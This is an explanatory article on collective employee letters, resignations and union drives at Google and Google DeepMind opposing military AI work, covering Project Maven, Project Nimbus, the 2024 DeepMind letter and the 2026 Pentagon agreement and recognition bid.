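# Employee Letters Against Military AI at Google and Google DeepMind

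## What is a collective employee letter, and what military work was at issue?

A collective employee letter is a statement that many employees of one organisation sign and send to its management, usually to ask for a change. It may concern pay, hours, or what the organisation makes and whom it sells to. Google employees have used such letters to object to military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 thousands of them signed one against the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed another asking the company to end military access to their technology. According to TIME, Google had met none of their requests three months later.

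Neither letter had legal force, so management could answer or ignore it. Terms that economists developed in the 1970s and 1980s help explain why people sign such letters anyway and why an employer might give in.

### Exit, voice and collective voice

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A person whom an organisation disappoints can leave, which is exit, or stay and try to get the problem fixed by talking about it, which is voice. A diner whose soup is too salty can eat somewhere else next time or tell the chef. Eating elsewhere is simpler, but the restaurant doesn't learn why the customer left. The book assumed that exit generally takes no effort unless loyalty holds a person back, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. Hirschman later said this reasoning was fit for normal times. The protests of 1970, after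 US troops invaded Cambodia and National Guardsmen shot students at Kent State University, had reminded him that it does not always hold. His correction fits letters about war, since most signers stand to gain nothing for themselves.

The original theory was about consumers, who, unlike employees, cannot be fired for complaining. The best-known workplace version comes from Richard Freeman and James Medoff's *What Do Unions Do?* (1984). *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, a history of the subject, credits them as the first to apply the theory to employees. They argued that unions provide "collective voice", which means employees act together to change what their employer does instead of complaining alone or leaving. They gave two reasons why voice at work needs to be collective to be effective.

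The first is that many features of a workplace are public goods, meaning that everyone there gets them or nobody does. Freeman and Medoff had in mind features like lighting, safety and the pension plan. An employee who spends months getting the lighting improved has improved it for every colleague, so each is tempted to let somebody else do the work, which is known as the free-rider problem. The same problem applies to a company's choice of customers. If Google drops a military contract, it does so for all its staff, including those who never spoke up, while anyone who objects alone takes on all the effort and risk. A letter makes joining in very easy, but the free-rider problem remains because somebody still has to draft it and collect names.

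The second reason is fear. Freeman and Medoff wrote in *The Two Faces of Unionism* (1979) that "individual protest is dangerous" because the employer can fire the protester. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss ten people over a dispute. If only ten have signed a letter, all of them may lose their jobs. If three thousand have signed, each runs a risk of one in three hundred, and the company has to explain why it picked those ten. Freeman and Medoff also wrote that American courts protect workers who act together from retaliation, even where there is no union, but do not protect a worker who protests alone.

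Freeman and Medoff were writing about the terms on which people work, and it is much less settled whether the same legal protection covers staff who object to a customer. The protection also comes from American law, and DeepMind is based in London. Even where the law protects workers, employers may still try to retaliate. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 44 US organisers, describes retaliation against tech workers, including firings and mass layoffs, as increasingly common. (Three of its four authors had been heavily involved in union campaigns.) In November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in internal protests. The company said they had breached data security. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal body that enforces US labour law, issued a complaint against Google. The one-in-three-hundred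 calculation also depends on every name on the list being alike, but organisers stand out, as do foreign staff on H-1B visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

A letter also shows management how widely staff hold an objection, which resignations show less well. Freeman and Medoff argued that a firm without a union pays attention to the "marginal" worker, the one who might actually leave, who tends to be young and easy to employ elsewhere. It can largely ignore workers who are unlikely to leave, but a letter makes some of their objections visible. The number of signatures is a rough measure, because some people who agree will be too nervous to sign and some who sign will not care very much. Signing takes little effort, so a signature is weaker evidence than a resignation of how strongly someone objects.

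A letter cannot force an employer to act. Lewin criticized Freeman and Medoff for stressing voice and playing down power, which he thought any account of conflict at work had to include. His criticism is debatable when applied to their view of unions, since they did describe unions as a source of worker power that dilutes managers' authority. In their 1979 paper, they reported that 99 percent of major US union contracts let workers file formal grievances and 95 percent sent unresolved disputes to arbitration, where an outsider decides. But the criticism fits letters very well, because a letter gives employees no recourse to an arbitrator. It works only if management is persuaded or worries that bad publicity, trouble with recruitment, or the departure of people it needs might follow.

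### Other ways to object

The mildest alternative to a letter is a question at a staff meeting. The questioner risks little and may get an answer on the spot, but management controls the meeting. Google employees had long been able to ask general questions at company-wide meetings about how executives ran the firm. In late 2019, after a series of leaks, the company held these meetings less often and limited them to products and business strategy.

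Refusing to do a particular piece of work goes further, since the employer then has to find someone else to do it. The effect depends on how hard the person is to replace, and refusing leaves a named individual exposed to retaliation. In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer shouted at a company event that they refused to build technology that "empowers genocide". Google fired the engineer, though it is hard to say whether this was for the refusal or for the public protest.

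In a walkout, many employees stop work at once, often for a few hours. About 20,000 Google employees walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct by executives, and the board opened an investigation. Several organisers later said that Google had retaliated against them, which the company denied. When dozens of staff held sit-ins in April 2024 over Google's cloud contract with Israel, the company fired 28 people, and organisers later put the total at 50. The difference in size probably affected how Google responded, but the sit-ins also involved occupying an executive's office, and Google was by then a less tolerant employer.

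An employee who resigns shows the employer that the objection is serious but loses their say inside the company. Threatening to resign can be more effective than resigning, at least while the employer believes the threat.

A union differs from all of these because it outlasts the dispute that produced it. It can also gain a legal right to bargain, though this is hard. In the United States, a union normally has to win a majority among the employees it wants to represent, in an election that the National Labor Relations Board oversees. In Britain, it needs union recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or under a legal order, that the union may bargain for a group of staff. Google workers announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021 with a little over 400 members. Sum and colleagues call it a minority union, which people join and pay dues to but which cannot negotiate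 a collective agreement. On issues like military contracts, it is therefore closer to a permanent letter-writing group than to a traditional union.

Employees who object rarely use only one form of protest. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alexander Turner (2026) describes using several within a few months. Turner, then a research scientist at the lab, learned in January 2026 that Google sold cloud services to US immigration enforcement agencies. He emailed the chief executives of Google, Google Cloud and DeepMind, and got no reply. As the US Department of Defense pressed AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, he posted an objection in an internal discussion channel. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He approached them privately, and within a day or two had about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Google still signed a deal with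 the department, and Turner resigned.

Turner's reasoning about exit refines Freeman and Medoff's point about the marginal worker. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, but that losing ten people it could not easily replace might be enough. This is one participant's guess, which he never got to test. If he is right, management may care less about how many people sign a letter than about who signs it.

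### Google, Google Cloud and DeepMind

Google is the main business of its parent company, Alphabet. Google Cloud sells computing and AI services to outside customers, including governments and armed forces. DeepMind does AI research. It began as an independent company in London, and Google bought it in 2014.

According to TIME, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise as part of the sale to Google that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. 9to5Google, summarising a profile in The Economist's *1843* magazine, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the acquisition. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and it gave an ethics board sole control over any artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities)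 that the lab might create. These arrangements were between the company's sellers and its buyer. Staff who joined later could point to the promise, and many evidently took it seriously, but they had not negotiated it.

DeepMind operated with a good deal of independence for some years, but TIME describes how it then lost its safeguards. The independent ethics board that DeepMind's leaders had hoped would govern the use of its technology met only once. Google's AI Principles, company-wide rules first published in June 2018, soon replaced the board but did not rule out selling AI to military customers. In 2021 the lab's leaders tried to win more autonomy from Google and failed. In 2023, as competition in AI intensified, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team.

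The merger brought the lab much closer to the commercial side of the company. Google bundled DeepMind's technology into software that Google Cloud sold to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. A researcher who objected to military work could therefore have no say over the sale, even though the lab's founders had objected to such work too. One DeepMind employee told TIME in April 2024, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more."

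### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. The project first applied computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to drone video. By the end of that year, people had labelled about 150,000 images by hand to train the software. Google's contract was worth an estimated $9 million, a trivial sum for the company. The project's leaders presented it as a tool to help human analysts rather than an autonomous weapon. But Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran it, also said that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Engineers who read that might understandably have worried about how their work would be used.

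Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion, announced in April 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Israel's finance ministry said at the outset that it would serve the defence establishment as well as civilian departments. The terms forbid the companies from denying service to particular government bodies, including the military, or cutting it off because of a boycott. Google has said that the contract is for ministries using its ordinary commercial cloud, and is not aimed at secret or very sensitive computing, or at military uses "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". TIME reported in April 2024 that Google had a direct contract to supply the Israeli military under the wider deal. The two statements can both be true, because Google's wording does not exclude military uses such as payroll or warehouse management.

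The two projects differ in how much the seller knows about the use of its technology. Maven was a military project with a stated purpose and a defined job for the company, so an engineer assigned to it could find out roughly what the software was for. Nimbus supplies general-purpose tools that a military can also buy. The same tools can sort images for a hospital, a transport ministry or an army, and the engineers who build them don't need to know which customer is using them for what.

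Google's main controls over a cloud customer are therefore its terms of service and an acceptable use policy that forbids using its products for violence that can cause death or serious injury. To enforce these rules, Google needs to know what the customer is doing. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of how governments use its infrastructure, so it may be difficult or even impossible to check whether a customer has broken the policy. Employees who want to object have even less information. The DeepMind staff who wrote in 2024 had to rely on press reports for evidence of what the Israeli military was buying and doing.

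## How did the 2018 petition end Google's work on Project Maven, and did the result last?

Most of the Google employees who objected to Maven learned about the contract late. Google won it in September 2017, but few people outside the cloud division knew about it until February 2018. The secrecy was partly deliberate. In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team told colleagues that the company was working through a partner, the Virginia contractor ECS Federal. The terms barred any press release without mutual consent.

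The emails also cast doubt on the $9 million usually given as the contract's value. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, gave that figure when she told uneasy staff that the deal was "only" that big. Black had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the $250 million as a forecast of Google's revenue, though Black's wording could also describe the Pentagon's total budget for Maven. Black also linked the work to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing, which gave Google another reason to want it. This was apparently a reference to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

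Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned in the same exchange that the press might accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. Black thought the news would get out eventually and asked whether it would be better to release it "on our terms", but Google never did.

### The letter and the wider protest

Early in 2018, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) bases this account on four current and former employees who spoke anonymously. Google declined to comment. One employee said Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, while another said the engineers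 reduced its scope. Google could easily have found other people to build it, so the refusal probably mattered most as an example. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and the employees who described the episode thought it had helped set off the larger protests.

Liz Fong-Jones, another engineer, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, and the news spread on a company mailing list. About a week later, on 6 March, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made it public. Employees then drafted a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* on 4 April. Most later accounts give about 4,000, but *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018), a Reuters story on Firstpost,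 gives more than 4,600.

The letter demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Global News printed the letter in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*.

The signers argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to a customer. They considered it unacceptable to help the US government with military surveillance, "and potentially lethal outcomes", whoever made the final decision. They also appealed to the company's own interests, which might persuade executives who saw nothing wrong with drone surveillance. Google was already struggling to keep the public's trust, they wrote, and the contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

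Greene had already assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this excluded only a narrow set of uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* records a company spokesman saying that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project. But the letter quotes Greene's assurances, so people who signed that text had seen at least the outline of the company's defence.

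Greene later debated the contract with Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who helped lead the opposition, and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president and internet pioneer. They held the debate three times in one day so that staff around the world could watch. According to Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018), which quotes The New York Times, Greene insisted that Maven did not use AI for offensive purposes. Whittaker answered that it was hard to draw a line around how the military would use it. Both had a point, because software that labels a truck in a video does not fire at the truck, but someone choosing targets may rely on the label.

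By the middle of May about a dozen employees had resigned. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April, complained about poor communication and said managers seemed surprised by how controversial the project was. More than 700 employees joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some of them planned a public rally in San Francisco for July, to coincide with a Google conference.

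Academics also supported the employees through the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). It had more than 700 supporters by mid-May and 1,179 by 25 June, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They backed the employees' demands and also asked Google to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Their main concern was targeted killing, especially strikes on people whom the military selects by patterns of behaviour instead of known acts. They expected commanders to cut back human review as trust in the software grew. They also feared that the military might obtain Google's data on its users.

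### What Google conceded

On 1 June 2018 Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven objectives. They also listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy: weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; technologies likely to cause overall harm; and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. In the same post Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

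Google therefore met the first demand late and incompletely. The signers had asked for immediate cancellation, but Google worked on Maven for almost another year and then let the contract run out. It also kept a small connection to the project. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another company would take over and would use ordinary Google Cloud computing, but not Google's AI services, for some of the work. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

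Google met the second demand less fully. It wrote and published a policy, but the policy's term "weapons" covers much less than the petition's "warfare technology". It is not clear that the new rules would have ruled out Maven. Google had always maintained that labelling drone footage was non-offensive work, and a reviewer who accepted this could have concluded that the software's main purpose was not to injure anyone. The surveillance rule might have excluded it, depending on whose norms the reviewer applied. The principles also included no explicit promise about contractors, and Google enforced them through its own internal reviews. The signers wanted a permanent policy, but Google said from the start that it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

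### Whether the letter caused the decision

The most direct evidence is what Greene reportedly told staff on 1 June. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a Gizmodo report in which three people said Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Greene reportedly added that Google had taken on the project when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. This account is second-hand, and "backlash" could mean press criticism as well as staff protest. But Google's own salespeople expected the work to grow, and it is hard to see a commercial reason for giving it up. The Pentagon does not seem to have pushed Google out either, since a spokeswoman said the same day that the department valued all its partners on the project.

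In *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) also wrote that Google was hoping to head off a rebellion by its staff. It is much harder to tell how far the letter itself was responsible. Fortune (2018) reported that Greene offered staff a set of ethical standards in April, when more than 3,000 people had signed, but she did not offer to end the contract. She announced its end on 1 June, only after the resignations, the academics' letter and a week of bad press, which included a long New York Times account of the dispute on 30 May and the leaked emails on 31 May. This timing suggests that the signatures alone would not have been enough, although Google may have made its decision before announcing it.

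The protest as a whole very probably ended the contract. The letter contributed by showing how many people objected and what they wanted, which made it easier for journalists and academics to take up the cause.

### The case against the protest

Google's executives told staff that the work would help save lives. Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018) explained in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* that better analysis of drone footage could help operators recognise terrorists and so reduce civilian casualties. They added that the Pentagon was unlikely to give up on AI just because Google had, and that China and other countries were already investing heavily in AI for defence. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, had compared the race for AI to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

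The letter also raised the question of who should decide which tools the armed forces have. Elected governments are responsible for national defence, and voters can remove them. The signers were about 5 percent of Google's full-time staff, and nobody had elected them to make that decision.

The signers could answer that they had asked only their own employer to stop building Maven and were not deciding for the country, since the Pentagon could still buy the software elsewhere. They had also rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were involved too, because Google's reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. The academics had a better answer on civilian casualties. They argued that the problem with drone strikes was partly whom the United States chose to kill and on what evidence, which more accurate image recognition would not fix. They also pointed out that Google had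 gone into military work without public debate, so it was odd to accuse only its critics of bypassing democracy.

The critics' two main claims, that the protest was futile and that it damaged national defence, are hard to reconcile in their strongest forms. The protest did little damage if the Pentagon could easily replace Google, but if it could not, the protest was not futile and the signers needed to think harder about the harm it could do.

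### After Google left

Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, took over Google's work on Maven, and by March 2026 at least 32 companies were involved. Congressional negotiators agreed to fund a $250 million request for Maven for 2021, the annual figure Black had predicted. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven Smart System, the software that military staff now use, from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

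Maven has also moved much closer to the use of weapons. It now combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, suggests targets, and, once a person decides to fire, can send the order directly to a weapon. US forces used it to narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The Washington Post reported that it also helped them choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran, where they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Close to 25,000 US personnel were using it by March 2026. The signers' warning about how the military might use the technology has held up well, although other companies built most of the present system. The academics' forecast has come only partly true, since people still approve the targets.

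For a while, the protest did affect what else Google would sell. Fortune (2018) reported that the company dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018, objecting to the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one supplier and saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. Google may also have withdrawn because it expected to lose, in which case it gave up little. It lacked security certificates that Amazon and Microsoft already held, and BNN Bloomberg had warned in June that it might struggle to win parts of JEDI without features like the air gap. If the engineers' refusal did delay the air gap, though, employees may have influenced the outcome in this way too.

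Google never fully withdrew from military AI. By July 2019, some employees were complaining that the company still helped get AI to the Pentagon and the police indirectly, by supporting others with money and technology instead of taking controversial contracts itself, according to The Intercept (2019).

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge. In an accompanying post, Google's *Responsible AI*, senior vice president James Manyika and DeepMind head Demis Hassabis presented the change as part of a regular policy review. One reason they gave was that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the new version promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with, among other things, international law and human rights. The old principles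 named things Google would not build, so an employee could object that a weapons project broke the rules. Under the new ones, Google can build the same project if it decides the oversight is adequate.

The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. It was a company policy, not an agreement with staff, so Google could withdraw it without anyone's consent. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

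## What did the 2024 DeepMind letter ask for, and what followed?

In a letter dated 16 May 2024, DeepMind staff tried to hold Google to the AI Principles that came out of the Maven protest. Google removed the weapons pledge about nine months later. TIME, which saw a copy of the letter and reported on it in August 2024, counted nearly 200 signers, about 5 percent of the lab. Roughly the same share of Google's full-time staff had signed the Maven petition.

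A month before the letter, Google had fired dozens of employees over the sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. The firings may help explain why the DeepMind signers were so careful. They circulated their letter inside the lab, named no military, wrote that they believed the lab's leaders shared their concerns, and stressed that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict".

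Their evidence, though, was mostly about Israel. They linked to TIME's April report that Google had a direct contract with the Israeli military. They also linked to articles alleging that the military used AI for mass surveillance and to pick bombing targets in Gaza, and that Israel's government required weapons firms to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. Leaving Israel out of the text probably made it easier for colleagues who disagreed about the war to sign.

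### What the signers wanted

The signers asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate allegations that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a governance body to prevent such customers from using it in future.

The signatories argued that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturing went against the AI Principles. This overstated what the principles ruled out. Google had always left itself room for some military work, and the principles also allowed it to build technology that might do harm if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

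A narrower argument would have been much harder to dismiss. If the Israeli military was using Google's tools for mass surveillance or to choose targets, that could well have broken the rules on surveillance and on technology that facilitates injury. The signers had only press reports as evidence, so they needed the investigation to find out whether this was happening.

### Management's answer

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded to the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weapons or mass surveillance. She added that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that she was proud of Google's record on responsible AI.

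Ibrahim's promise about weapons covered what DeepMind itself builds, but the signers were worried about what Google Cloud sells and what customers do with it. A general-purpose model can end up in a military system even if no one at DeepMind designed a weapon. The terms of service do cover customers, but Google reportedly sees little of what governments do on its cloud, so it would have trouble catching a breach.

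Google responded publicly with its standard statement that Nimbus is not aimed at military work related to weapons or intelligence. The signers had already written that this statement did not deny that Google's technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. One of them told TIME it was "so specifically unspecific" that nobody understood any better what it meant.

Three months after the letter, Google had done none of the things the signers asked for, according to four people who spoke to TIME. One complained of "no meaningful response from leadership". Ibrahim had responded, but without taking up any of the requests. Google's failure to investigate is the most telling omission, because it could have looked into the allegations without cancelling a contract or losing a customer. It may have thought an investigation would intrude on its customers' privacy, though TIME does not report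 Ibrahim giving that reason.

### The start of the union drive

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge, and with it much of the text the signers had relied on. Staff who wanted to restrict military work then needed another basis for their demands. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, dates the start of the union drive to this change. One employee told WIRED that DeepMind had emphasised its principles and "red lines" when the employee joined. Unlike the signers of a letter, a recognised union would at least have a right to negotiate with management.

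The DeepMind staff organised through the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers. The CWU and a larger union, Unite, were also campaigning for recognition across Google's British workforce, mostly over more ordinary complaints. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and worries about pay and disciplinary procedures. The two unions took a claim against Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition. The committee published a page on the case in November 2025, and Google UK still had no recognised union in May 2026.

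### The classified agreement

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Alexander Turner, who had organised the petition to Jeff Dean, also tried to give management an alternative to offer the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force, barred the use of AI to profile people not already under investigation, and created a review body of seven senior staff. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. Turner says he never received their assessment. He warns that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations.

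Internal objections still had some influence. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, officially citing a lack of resources. In March, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018 and might back out again. They had also noticed that Google researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company that had refused the Pentagon's terms.

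In late April, more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified AI work. Turner thought this was the wrong limit but signed because he preferred it to no limit. A ban on all classified work is crude, since it also excludes harmless uses such as translation or logistics, but Google could comply without monitoring anything. Classified networks are cut off from Google's own cloud, so the company would find it even harder to enforce a list of forbidden uses there than it already did on Nimbus.

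News of the letter came out on 27 April. By the next day the press was reporting that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) says this includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

Press reports quoted by Turner give some of the terms. The two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner argues that "should not" is not binding, and Google's lack of a veto supports him. Even if the clause were binding, the Pentagon would in practice decide what counts as appropriate oversight when the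 system runs on a classified network.

Google defended the agreement as support for national security. Its spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, told The New York Times that the company was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies doing this work. She said Google remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Management also told staff that giving the government access to commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible approach.

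In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to deals similar to Google's. Anthropic had not, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic was challenging this in court. Refusing would therefore have been a commercial risk for Google, which management could reasonably weigh against the objections of its staff.

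Hassabis had made a broader case for military work in an interview after Google dropped its weapons pledge. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values could not be taken for granted, and that nothing had changed about Google's principles, because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 principles did include this test, but they also included outright bans that applied regardless of its result, and Google had removed those bans.

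### The request for union recognition

On 5 May 2026, a week after the news of the agreement, the CWU announced that DeepMind staff had asked management to recognise both it and Unite. It said 98 percent of its DeepMind members who voted had backed the request. The figure is weak evidence of support across DeepMind, because people who have already joined a union are likely to want it recognised, and the wider staff had not voted. Google pointed this out in its reply to Nolan.

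The staff wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body, much as the 2024 signers had, and made a newer demand for an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. According to the CWU, the wider campaign would include protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

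Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented this as a historic first, but Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted that the move opened a 20-working-day negotiation period, delaying any legal process that could force recognition.

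The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the negotiations to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith throughout and had listened both to employees who opposed a union and to those who wanted one.

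### The resignations and the non-disparagement clause

Turner resigned over the classified agreement. In his July essay, he said he knew of only one other person who had left because of it, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass".

Sofia Liguori's departure in October drew more attention. She was a research engineer in London who worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. According to Breese, she returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and wrote to her immediate colleagues about Project Nimbus. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She said moderators deleted any news article she posted in internal channels that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. She also joined the union drive and signed the April letter to Pichai.

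*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. Her letter told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm.

Liguori also published her employment terms, which included a clause banning her for life from disparaging the company. She risked a lawsuit by speaking to the press, and said this frightened her more than being fired, which she had always been prepared for. She looked into other leading AI labs and concluded that none had a clause as restrictive. The clause undermines one of the main advantages of resigning, which is that former employees can usually criticise a company more freely than current ones.

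Google gave way within weeks. Breese reports that in early November an executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) adds that Google would ease the terms for new hires. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the company was also looking to amend existing contracts. An amendment would protect former staff better than a promise not to sue, which a later management could abandon. The concession Liguori won concerned what people may say about Google and did not change its military contracts.

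### The application to the Central Arbitration Committee

On 12 November 2026 the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for recognition at DeepMind. Steinhorn says staff will soon vote in a union election, but Bot Mutiny is more cautious and probably more accurate. The unions have asked the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. Staff expect one in the coming months, but nobody has given a date.

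The Central Arbitration Committee first has to accept the application. Its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) says that it accepted most applications that year, so the unions' chances at this stage are good. In another 2026 case, involving security and reception staff, the committee took 29 days to rule on whether to accept an application. At that pace it would rule on the DeepMind application around 11 December. If it accepts, the two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of staff the union would represent, and the committee decides if they cannot. This step could matter at DeepMind because estimates of the group's size differ. WIRED put it at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn put it at 1,200.

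A change in the law has made it easier for the unions to win recognition. The government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that, since 6 April 2026, unions no longer have to show that most of the workers are likely to support recognition. In a ballot they need only a majority of the votes cast. Previously, at least 40 percent of the bargaining unit also had to vote in favour, or 480 people in a group of 1,200. The organisers hope more than half the office will vote. If 601 people did, 301 votes would be enough.

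British law has also given unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British sites.

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's main legal argument is that staff could bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. This is close to correct about what the law can force an employer to negotiate. Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which governs compulsory recognition, defines collective bargaining as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to cover other matters. The unions have used the same formula. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining on those three subjects, and in May DeepMind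 used almost the same words to describe the request it had turned down, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

If the unions win, DeepMind will have to negotiate over salaries and leave, but not over the Pentagon agreement, an ethics body or the right to refuse work. The law still allows it to discuss those issues, and the unions could accept less on pay in return for concessions on ethics. The right to refuse is probably the easiest of their demands to win this way, since Google could grant it without giving up any customers.

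## Why did the two letters end differently?

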